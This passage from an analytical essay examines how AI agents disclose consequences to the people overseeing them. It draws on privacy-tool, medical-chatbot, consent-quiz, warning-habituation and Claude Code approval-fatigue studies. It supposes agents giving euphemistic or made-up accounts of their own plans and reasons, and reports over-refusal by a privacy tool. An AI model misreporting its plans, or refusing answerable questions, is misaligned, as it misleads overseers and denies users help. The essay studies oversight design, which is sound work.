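| Correct answers out of three | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Time taken | 15.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in managing privacy, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

This is the best result for the optimists. The people without the agent spent nearly 16 minutes on the policy, far longer than almost anyone normally does, so using the agent worked better than reading the policy, not just better than skipping it.

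I would be careful with this result, though. The test had only three questions, on data collection, data sharing and users' rights, and the agent's overview has a category for each. The agent also gives the overview before the user asks anything, so the experiment can't separate what people learned by asking from what they learned by reading the overview. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. Sun and colleagues give the effect on time as 2.32 standard deviations, but their own averages and spreads imply about 4.7. The figures for difficulty have a similar problem. The comprehension result is consistent with the numbers behind it, so I would not dismiss it.

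The rise in trust has a downside as well as a benefit, because the model behind the agent missed many relevant passages in a separate test. On policies that people had already annotated, GPT-4o-mini was right about 90% of the time when it put a passage in a category, but it found only 53% of the passages it should have, and only 16% of those about how long a company keeps data. If the agent had the same weakness, its users gave a trust rating of 4.5 out of five to an overview with large gaps.

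Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* that people understood more with a similar tool, but they don't give the number of participants or the scores, so their result adds little.

### Capable models, poor results

The most discouraging evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Three groups consulted a language model, and a fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

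The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a model did better than the people using one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller for the level of care. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a model.

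The conversations show where the knowledge went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made a narrow answer more likely. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

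An even larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Models did so in about two thirds of conversations, but people gave that condition as an answer in at most about half of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. They had to pick the useful item from a list of two or three, which is warning dilution on a very small scale.

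The clinic's manager could run into both problems. She knows about the dispute and the agent has information about the log, just as the patient knows the symptoms and the model has the medical information. If she asks "Will this cause any trouble for us?" without mentioning the dispute, the agent may list the patient links and the billing firm and mention the log only in passing, so she could miss the warning even though it was in the answer.

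The manager's task is easier in one respect, because a direct question about the log has a direct answer, while diagnosis requires weighing several explanations. Bean and colleagues' participants also had no real symptoms and earned £2.25, so they had less reason to concentrate than someone who was ill. But they had the full scenario in front of them and could have copied it into the chat, whereas the manager may not realise that the dispute is relevant.

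### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. A newer model might put the most likely explanation first or ask for missing symptoms. Doctors rely heavily on questions about symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough for the correct diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. It argues that tests of medical AI usually skip the stage of gathering this information by giving the model a case that someone has already organized.

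Models don't necessarily ask clarifying questions by default. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary health chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, while a version designed to find out more asked a clarifying question in 87.7%. People preferred the second version and found it more helpful, but this doesn't show that they reached better conclusions.

Several studies have tested newer models, but without having people converse with them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on medical cases, written either as exam-style questions or as messages a patient might send. The format affected how often the models seemed to misjudge urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5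 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. But all three models tested sometimes underestimated urgency, left out warning signs and made major safety errors.

These results suggest that better models still make serious mistakes, but they can't show whether people now get more out of using them. Simulating the people doesn't solve this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores on particular scenarios did not predict real people's scores. A developer who tested an agent's disclosures on a simulated manager could therefore be much too optimistic about how well they work.

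### What goes wrong in the answers

PRISMe's makers checked every answer it gave. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), an earlier paper on the same study, reports problems in 60 of the 368 answers (16.3%). The problems fall into eight kinds, of which two come from the software around the model and six from the model itself.

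The researchers then tried a common remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The revised tool searches the policy for up to four relevant passages and answers from those. If it finds too little, it replies that it can't answer reliably. The researchers gave it 339 of the original questions, leaving out 29 that depended on earlier parts of a conversation, and it answered 196.

| Problem | Original, 368 answers | Revised, 196 answers |
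|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer because the tool had captured only part of the policy | 13 | 0 |
| Missing link or instructions because the tool read only plain text | 4 | 1 |
| Made-up information (hallucination) | 5 | 0 |
| Euphemistic language | 12 | 0 |
| Relevant information left out | 12 | 5 |
| Generic answer to a specific question | 8 | 2 |
| Misunderstood question | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed signals | 2 | 2 |
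| Wrong inference from the right passage | 0 | 1 |

Some of these problems are easy to notice, such as a generic answer. The person can ask again, and participants usually fixed misunderstandings that way. Made-up facts and omissions are harder to spot. One answer claimed that outside auditors checked how PayPal anonymises data, although the policy did not say so. Another recommended a service with weaker privacy as an alternative. The first answer would reassure someone who asked about audits out of worry, and they would probably ask nothing further.

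Those who ask the least may also be the least likely to catch such errors. Freiberger and colleagues consider novices and minimalistic users the most vulnerable to made-up information, because targeted explorers tended to ask for evidence from the policy. But expertise doesn't fully protect people either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions with a model that was sometimes wrong or cited the wrong passages. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

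### The cost of refusing to guess

The revised PRISMe made nothing up, but it declined to answer 143 of the 339 questions (42%). Many of these refusals were right, since 45 of the questions were about something outside the policy and for another 42 the policy was too vague to support an answer. If a company won't say how it limits the data it collects, telling the user so is more useful than giving a plausible guess.

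The other 56 refusals are more troubling. In 13 cases the tool had captured only part of the policy, and in 43 it missed a relevant passage or the question required reading the policy as a whole. In one of these, a person asked about security measures, and the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls. The tool gave its standard reply that "the privacy policy does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question". A reader could easily conclude that the company had no security measures to describe. "I did not find this" would have been accurate and given the person a reason to look elsewhere.

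Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. The revision removed five made-up answers and 12 euphemistic ones, and made 40 answers noticeably more precise. An honest refusal is usually better than a false assurance for a manager about to delete something permanently, since she can check before she approves. But someone casually comparing bookshops would probably stop asking after 143 refusals. The researchers replayed old questions without the people who had asked them, so they could not observe whether anyone would stop.

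Putting these results into the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how often the manager must ask before layering beats the full list for the omitted items:

| Source of the estimate | Questions that lead to a good answer | How often she must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 90% | 22% |
| Original PRISMe, answers without a problem | 84% | 24% |
| Revised PRISMe, correct answers to all questions | 55% | 37% |
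| People using models in Bean and colleagues' study | Under 34.5% | Over 58% |

None of these rows fits the clinic exactly. The PRISMe figures measure only the quality of the answer, not whether the person understood it, and the 55% counts the 45 correct refusals as failures. The last row comes from a harder task. Still, every row after the first raises a threshold that people in the genetics trial already missed on most topics.

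### Asking an agent about its own plan

A privacy policy exists before anyone asks about it, so a researcher can compare an answer with the text. PRISMe's remedy depends on this. When the manager asks the agent what will happen to the access log, there is no such text to search, and her question really contains three:

- **How the storage system works.** The provider's documentation may say whether the log survives when an account closes. Retrieval can help here, much as it did for PRISMe.
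- **What the migration will cause.** No document says how the billing firm's software will react when its folder moves. The agent has to predict this, though it could first try the move on a few copied files.
- **What the agent will do.** It may say that it will keep the old account open for a month. If a transfer then fails and it switches to another method, an answer that was accurate at nine o'clock may be false by ten.

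The agent's list of 40 consequences is not a substitute for the missing text, because the agent wrote the list too, and an answer can agree with it and still be false. If the agent never foresaw the loss of the log, the manager would find nothing about it in the list and might conclude that the log was safe.

An agent may also be unreliable when asked about its own reasons. Some of PRISMe's made-up answers were about its own assessment of the policy, the closest thing in that study to asking an agent to explain itself. If the manager asks the agent why it chose those three consequences for the first layer, it could likewise give a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it chose them.

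An agent's answer may also be slanted without being false. PRISMe repeated euphemisms from the privacy policies, for example telling a user that TikTok shares data mainly with "trusted partners". Tying its answers to specific passages removed that language, but an agent describing its own plan writes both the passage and the answer, so both may contain euphemisms. An agent trained to finish jobs or win approval might say "the old account's records will be cleared as part of the clean-up", which is accurate but makes it easy for a user to approve the deletion without much thought.

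The person asking can influence the answer too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high when a message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the low end is a large effect. A manager who asks "We won't need anything from the old account, will we?" may similarly make the answer she hopes for more likely.

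A developer could test for this before release by asking the agent the same question in neutral, hopeful and worried wording and comparing the answers. It could also run migrations on test accounts and check the agent's predictions against what happened. The second test matters more, because an agent that is wrong about how the storage system works will give the same wrong answer however the manager words her question.

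## Can the AI check understanding instead of waiting to be asked?

The layering described so far depends on the manager opening something or asking a question, and people seldom do either. An agent can instead ask her whether anyone is disputing who looked at a patient's record and, if she says yes, tell her about the access log. She can answer without knowing what an access log is or suspecting that the agent has left anything out. This is the best reply defenders of layering have to the evidence that people don't ask.

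An agent can take the initiative in several ways. It can ask about the principal's situation and raise only the consequences relevant to it. It can wait to disclose a consequence until the step where it matters. Or it can run a comprehension check, going ahead only after the principal shows that she understands a consequence.

### Asking about her situation

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 clinics are in a dispute that makes the log vital. If the agent asks every manager one question that takes ten seconds to answer, the managers spend less than three hours in total. The managers of those 20 clinics then all hear about the log, provided they answer correctly. With the values used earlier, those warnings are worth about $270,000.

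The manager may not answer correctly. She may not know that one of the doctors is handling a complaint, or she may not think of an angry letter as a dispute. The agent also has to connect logs with disputes, or it won't ask.

The AI also can't ask about all 37 consequences without bringing back the long list. A broader question, such as "Will a court, an insurer or a regulator need records from the old account?", covers both the log and the earlier versions of documents, but it is also easier to answer with a quick no. And Zheng and colleagues found that people miss more flaws in the part of a decision that an assistant has asked them about.

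Direct evidence is scarce. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* argues that language models could adjust explanations in real time to a patient's understanding and questions. But *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, found only five papers on AI that helps obtain consent. In one of them, a randomised trial, patients who asked GPT-3 questions understood the risks of a heart examination better than patients informed by a doctor in the usual way. The patients asked the questions in that trial, so it didn't test how well an AI would do if it asked first.

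### Waiting for the right step

The agent could also leave the log out of its opening list and mention it just before closing the old account. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that uses this kind of timing when it operates screens for blind and low-vision users. If it finds mid-task that several options fit the user's request, or that the request leaves something open, it pauses and lets the user choose.

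One reason to wait is that people can't judge details from an outline. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level command. The manager who approves "consolidate the accounts" may not realise that this includes deleting one. The paper also says that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

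The agent can also wait too long even if it never reaches that point. Moving the files will break patient links, and staff may need a week to send new ones, so a warning on the day of the move comes too late. The right time to warn the manager is the last moment when they can still act easily, and for some consequences that is before the work begins.

### A quiz before consent

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension checks as part of "pedagogical friction", their term for small obstacles that slow people down to teach them something. They asked 293 parents of children aged three to eight to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent saw the site's privacy policy in one of six versions, then answered six questions from memory. The pass mark was 80%, or five correct answers.

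In three of the versions, parents who failed had to review the material and take the quiz again, and they could not consent unless they passed. The quiz showed them which answers were wrong but not the right ones. In the other three versions, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever they scored. The combined pass rates below come from adding the published counts for both attempts:

| Version | Parents | Passed first time | Passed in one or two attempts | Median time on policy, first attempt | Found the time a burden |
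|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | No retake | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 19.1% | No retake | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 48 | 20.8% | 35.4% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 48 | 41.7% | 54.2% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |
| Highlighted, on six timed pages | 49 | 30.6% | No retake | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with explanations, on six timed pages | 55 | 14.5% | 43.6% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |

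The slides look best. They recapped the key terms as questions and answers, and parents had to spend at least five seconds on each. They added less time than the table suggests, because parents who had seen them finished the quiz faster. The median total time for a first attempt was 152 seconds with slides and 122 seconds with plain text.

The benefit is uncertain, however. Pass rates differed significantly across the six versions, but average scores did not. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the version in the last row, so the experiment does not establish that any version works better than plain text. The last version differs from the one above it mainly in its added explanations, yet only half as many parents passed the first time. The explanations may have drawn attention away from the highlighted terms, although the difference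 could be due to chance.

About two thirds of the parents who retook the quiz improved, but only 29 of 113 reached the pass mark. Part of the improvement may be due to elimination, since a parent who rules out their earlier wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of guessing right among the remaining three. The hardest question was about arbitration, a way of settling disputes outside court. Only 32.4% of all parents got it right at first, and 68.5% of those who missed it and retook the quiz got it wrong again. Like the access log, arbitration is an unfamiliar term that matters only if something goes wrong.

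In all, 84 of the 151 parents who had to pass to consent never passed. An agent with the same rule would refuse to start most of its jobs, and its designers would soon make the questions easier. Real users might also give up before finishing. Ma and colleagues do not report how many people they excluded for not completing the study, so the drop-out rate is unknown. They also paid parents for their time.

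Ma and colleagues report individual scores of 0.14 and 0.43, which are impossible on a six-question quiz, and their consent rates for two of the versions with retakes don't fit the number of parents who passed. Small differences between the versions are therefore best ignored.

### A quiz that nearly everyone passed

A consent chatbot for genetic research had much better results. Savage, LoTempio and colleagues (2023), in *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research*, studied families in which someone had a suspected but undiagnosed genetic disorder. The families could discuss consent with a staff member or go through a scripted chat, which ended with ten multiple-choice questions. Users had to get all ten right. When they got one wrong, the chatbot explained the correct answer in detail and asked the question again at the end.

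Of the 59 people who took the quiz, 76% passed on the first attempt and another 20% on the second. A member of staff contacted the two who failed twice. The chat took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 76 for a conversation with staff. The share of families who enrolled did not differ significantly between the two.

The questions were much easier than those about the privacy policy. One was whether taking part was compulsory. Another was whether there were any risks, and the right answer was "Yes, there may be risks", so a person could pass without being able to name one. The question people missed most often, with seven errors, was whether they would benefit from taking part. The correct answer was "Maybe, but not necessarily", and a family hoping for a diagnosis might well expect more than that. On a second attempt, users had also just read the right answer.

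The 59 were also a favourable group, because their families had chosen the chat, they had a strong reason to care about the research, and they had stayed until the quiz. Savage and colleagues had no pass rate from the staff conversations to compare with the chat's. Several of them worked for Invitae, a genetics company and partner in the project. The study shows that willing people will put up with a compulsory check and can pass an easy one, but not how many ordinary users would pass or whether the quiz taught people anything that a conversation would not have.

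Its handling of failure is worth copying, though. The two people who failed the quiz were sent to a member of staff, so the quiz helped find those who needed more help. If the manager's answer shows that she has misunderstood, the agent can likewise explain again or suggest that she talk to the clinic's lawyer.

### Saying it back

Clinicians use a more open-ended check called teach-back. They explain something, ask the patient to restate it in the patient's own words, correct any misunderstanding and ask again until the patient gets it right. Patients have no list of options to guess from. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends opening with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which presents the exercise as a test of the explanation rather than the patient.

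*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and found benefits in 19, but rated only four of the studies as strong. The outcomes ranged from recall to hospital readmissions and happiness, so the count doesn't mean that 19 studies found better understanding. In one study of people with diabetes, teach-back improved recall immediately but made no difference two weeks later. That is a problem when patients have to look after themselves at home, but it matters less when an agent's principal decides within minutes.

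The evidence from surgical consent is closer to the manager's case, and the gain was small. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of 575 patients at seven American veterans' medical centres. Patients who had to repeat back what they had heard scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others. Repeating back added 2.6 minutes, and ratings of decision quality were similar in both groups.

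Seely and colleagues describe another trial that found a more lasting effect. Patients awaiting back surgery took a 27-question test and got it back with corrections, and a nurse then telephoned to build on what each already knew. Six months after the operation, they still did better on knowledge tests than patients who had no such call, but the extra teaching may have helped as much as the test.

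An agent would at least remember to check. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. Training raised actual use to 53%. Doctors can't rely on patients to request a check, either. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that people's ratings of their own understanding differed from their test results. In Ma and colleagues' plain-text group, parents spent a median of ten seconds on the policy, yet agreed 81.5% of the time that they had fully read or understood it.

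### Passing without weighing the decision

A comprehension check can establish that the manager knows the log will disappear, but not that she has thought about whether the clinic needs it. Ma and colleagues gave parents a quiz and let them consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who had failed, 107 consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who had passed (96.9%). Understanding the policy seems to have had little effect on the decision.

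This may be because the website was fictitious and its policy fairly ordinary, so even a parent who understood it perfectly had little reason to refuse. Those who passed might have refused more often if the policy had been alarming. In Pearman and colleagues' study, for example, insurance customers became less willing to use the chatbot after re-reading its consent form.

People can also learn the answers without understanding why they matter. If the agent asks "Will the access log survive the move?" before every migration, the manager will soon know to click "No". A better question is one the agent needs answered to choose its next step, such as "Who might need to know, after Friday, which staff opened a patient's file?" She can still dismiss it by typing "nobody", but she has to think about her own clinic to answer it honestly.

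### Where should the clinic's agent stop?

Every check takes some of the attention that the short list saved. If each took 15 seconds, checking all 40 consequences would take ten minutes per job, or more than three hours a day for an agent that does 20 jobs daily. One check per job would take five minutes a day. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review requests less well when these become too frequent or rushed, so the extra checks could also lead people to answer the most important one less carefully.

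A stop is easiest to justify when the loss would be permanent and serious, the manager knows something the agent doesn't, and her answer could change what the agent does. In the clinic's case, that gives roughly this division:

| Consequence | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access log disappears | Stop before closing the old account | The loss is permanent, and the agent may not know about a dispute |
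| Earlier versions are lost | Ask about them at the same stop | The loss is permanent, and staff may know which versions matter |
| Patient links stop working | Put in the first layer and let her choose the date | Staff need time to send new links |
| Billing firm loses access | Put in the first layer and offer to restore access | The manager can reverse it |
| Folder names change, search is slow for a day | Leave in the second layer | Neither does much harm |

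So perhaps two of the 40 justify waiting for an answer, and one pause can cover both. The agent might say that closing the account will permanently erase all earlier versions of documents and the record of who opened each patient file, and ask who could still need either. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), approving an agent's steps well means keeping track of its plan and what it has already done, so the agent should also tell her that the files have moved safely and that she doesn't have to close the account today.

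Before interrupting the manager, the agent should look for a way to make the step reversible. It could export the log and the earlier versions, or keep the old account open for three months. Either would protect a manager who gives the wrong answer, which a quiz can't do. But a second copy of patient records creates a privacy risk and may cost money, so the clinic might still have to decide whether to keep one.

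An agent that decides when to interrupt also decides what the manager hears, as it does when it picks the first layer. *Morae* pauses only for choices its model recognises as unclear. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a design in which a coordinating program decides whether to pass on an agent's request for human input. A company that wanted quick approvals could set a high threshold for interruptions, or have the agent stop to check something harmless and record that the manager had understood it.

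The same design lets people write checkpoints into the specification beforehand. For example, a rule could forbid the agent to permanently delete records without an answer from the manager. The rule would not depend on the agent's judgement about whether the log matters, and an auditor could test whether the software enforces it. It would sometimes interrupt the manager over worthless files, and it would miss any harm that doesn't involve a deletion. At the clinic, though, the agent would have to ask about the old account even if it had ranked the log fortieth.

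## What happens when the disclosures keep coming?

If the agent must ask before deleting records, the manager gets one useful question about the access log, but she also gets a question about every other account and folder the agent closes. Even with layering, her 60 items a day add up to about 1,300 a month.

### A short message, seen many times

A single notice can overload a reader the first time it appears, but habituation builds up over repeated notices. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of a message on first seeing it, unconsciously compares later messages with that model, and responds less when they match. A five-word warning is too short to overload anyone, but the manager may still have stopped noticing it within days. Shortening it further won't fix that, but not showing it for a while might, because the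 brain's model fades in the meantime.

Ignoring a message that never changes saves effort and does no harm. Ignoring an agent's notices is riskier because they look alike but their contents differ. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people repeatedly clicked through the same dialogue box, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed. In another experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. A manager who has approved 19 notices in the same layout could approve the twentieth just as easily, even if its second line is about the log.

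### Five days in a scanner, three weeks with an app store

Attention starts to fall almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning.

Vance and colleagues followed the decline over a five-day working week. Each day, fifteen people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of computer security warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed. A polymorphic warning could carry a symbol or a red background, jiggle, or grow larger. Every warning appeared four times a day among pictures of ordinary software. Some of those pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

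People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. The researchers estimated that changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in eye movements by about a third within a day and a fifth across the week.

People can look less at a warning without making worse decisions, since they may already know what to do about it. To test this, the researchers secretly ran an Android app store and had 102 students install and rate three apps each weekday for three weeks. A list of permissions appeared before each installation. The researchers told the students to refuse any app whose list included permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on those four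 permissions, and they knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many risky apps.

At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The students saw an average of only 4.7 warnings a day, and more than a third of those were about risky apps. The manager would see many more notices, and a much smaller share of them would matter.

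A break helped here too. Students had about twice the odds of refusing the app when a risky warning came after a day or more without any, although the estimate is imprecise. If a serious question can wait until morning, the agent might do better to hold it than to ask at the end of a busy afternoon.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. None of the risky apps did any harm, so students may have stopped believing the warnings rather than stopped noticing them, and a new background colour would do little to restore belief. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were harmless for both groups, yet refusals fell steeply in only one. This supports habituation as the reason for the gap between the groups, but lost belief could still explain part of the decline in each.

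### Can a notice be kept fresh?

A language model could give every notice a new look and new wording. The experiments support only the new look, and that support is limited because refusals still fell by 11 percentage points. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the benefit lasted through a five-day experiment, but an agent might work for the same manager for years.

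Variety can also make disclosures harder to use. Readers in McDonald and colleagues' study found answers most easily in a standardised report, and Ayres and Schwartz want every warning box to look the same so that people learn to recognise it. The agent could keep its wording and layout consistent and save an unusual appearance for warnings about permanent losses. If routine notices jiggle too, the manager can't use the movement to recognise those warnings.

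The effect of making people interact with the text may also fade with repetition. Karegar, Pettersson and Fischer-Hübner (2020), in *The Dilemma of User Engagement in Privacy Notices*, gave 80 people consent forms in a laboratory. Some had to drag and drop items, swipe or tick boxes to agree, while others did not interact with the content. Dragging and dropping initially drew more attention to the items of data, but the difference disappeared after people had seen the forms repeatedly.

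Comprehension checks may also lose their effect with repetition, and researchers have mostly tested them on people who see them once or twice. The manager may think the first time she is asked "Who could still need these records?", but by her thirtieth account closure she may type "nobody" as automatically as she would click "Approve".

### What a 97% approval rate means

Software developers already work with agents that constantly ask for permission. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and shell command (an instruction run directly on the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue". Users approve 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's newsletter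 article *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

An approval rate that high is possible even if people are still reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about one of the bad ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

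Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The overall figure is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the decline is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

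People also turn the requests off. Anthropic's records of real use show that 62% of users have either disabled permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 43% have a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Someone who sets such a rule to avoid 50 harmless requests will also miss the dangerous one.

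### Reviewing the plan instead

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes up less often than a request to run a command, so people may have more attention to give it. A plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because it builds the wrong feature, so the 39% doesn't show how often people spot a danger.

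He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with plans whose quality they knew. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The ranges below cover the experiment's four groups:

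| Task | Original plan | Right to trust or distrust it | Quality out of 5, original | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
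| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Participants mostly trusted whatever plans they saw. On average, they were right half the time, the same as someone who trusted every original plan. Being able to edit the plans didn't make them better judges. Their edits improved the currency plan a little and made the correct plans worse.

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, so inattention is not the obvious explanation. The flaws were hard to see. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. A tutorial had explained that each step could hold one action, but the plan still read sensibly. "Consolidate the accounts" also reads sensibly and gives the manager no reason to think about a log, so she could miss the problem even if she gave the plan her full attention.

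The trip to Japan shows why an assistant still needs to stop for review at some points after a person approves its plan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Only 3–6% of people got the right result when the assistant ran automatically, compared with 22–23% when they could review each step.

The tasks were simulated and paid a bonus of five pence for a good plan or a correct result, so people had little to lose. The flawed plans also all came from tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskier. But people tended to trust a plan less when they perceived more risk, so this probably doesn't explain why they trusted the flawed plans so readily.

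### Saying less

Unlike a label, which shows the same warning to people who have already read it, an agent can adjust its disclosures to what the user already knows. If the manager chose the new folder names herself, the agent can remember that and leave them out of its report. It can also combine 20 small changes into one line, or carry out routine work without mentioning it.

Suppose that two of her 60 daily items really matter:

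| What the agent does | Lines she sees | Important items among them | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Leaves out 30 that she already knows | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Also combines 20 reversible changes into one line | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Does all this, but mistakes one important item for a routine one | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the share of notices that matter is still three times as high as at the start, so the manager would probably find the agent's notices more worthwhile than before, even though half of the important warnings are gone.

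Grouping has limits as well. If the agent saves up a week's notices, the manager gets a list of 300 items, which replaces habituation with overload. A summary line also puts the details in a second layer, which few people open. That is acceptable for changes she can reverse when somebody complains, but a daily summary comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

The agent also needs good evidence that she knows something. Showing it to her is not enough, since most people in Pearman and colleagues' surveys missed the main point of a notice they had just agreed to. Better evidence is that she raised the subject herself or made arrangements for it. Even then, the agent's memory can go out of date. She may truthfully say in March that nobody needs the access log, then receive a lawyer's letter about it in May. Or a new manager may take over the account, and the agent may fail to tell her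 things it had good reason to leave out for her predecessor.

### What silence costs

Fewer notices may mean that the manager pays more attention to those that remain. Let *a* be the chance that she acts on an important disclosure when she is fresh, *b* the chance after many repetitions, and *s* the share of important disclosures that the agent still shows. She acts on *s* × *a* of them with the filter and *b* without it, so the filter does better when *s* is greater than *b*/*a*. The experiments give very different values:

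| Evidence | Fresh (*a*) | After repetition (*b*) | Share the agent must keep (*b*/*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App warnings that always looked the same | 87% | 55% | 63% |
| App warnings that kept changing | 87% | 76% | 87% |
| Dangerous commands in Claude Code | 17% | 5% | 29% |

Even a poor filter helps if people tune out as badly as the testers may have, but the filter has to be good if changing the notices' appearance keeps most of people's attention. These thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that showing fewer notices would fully restore attention, and Vance and colleagues found only partial recovery.

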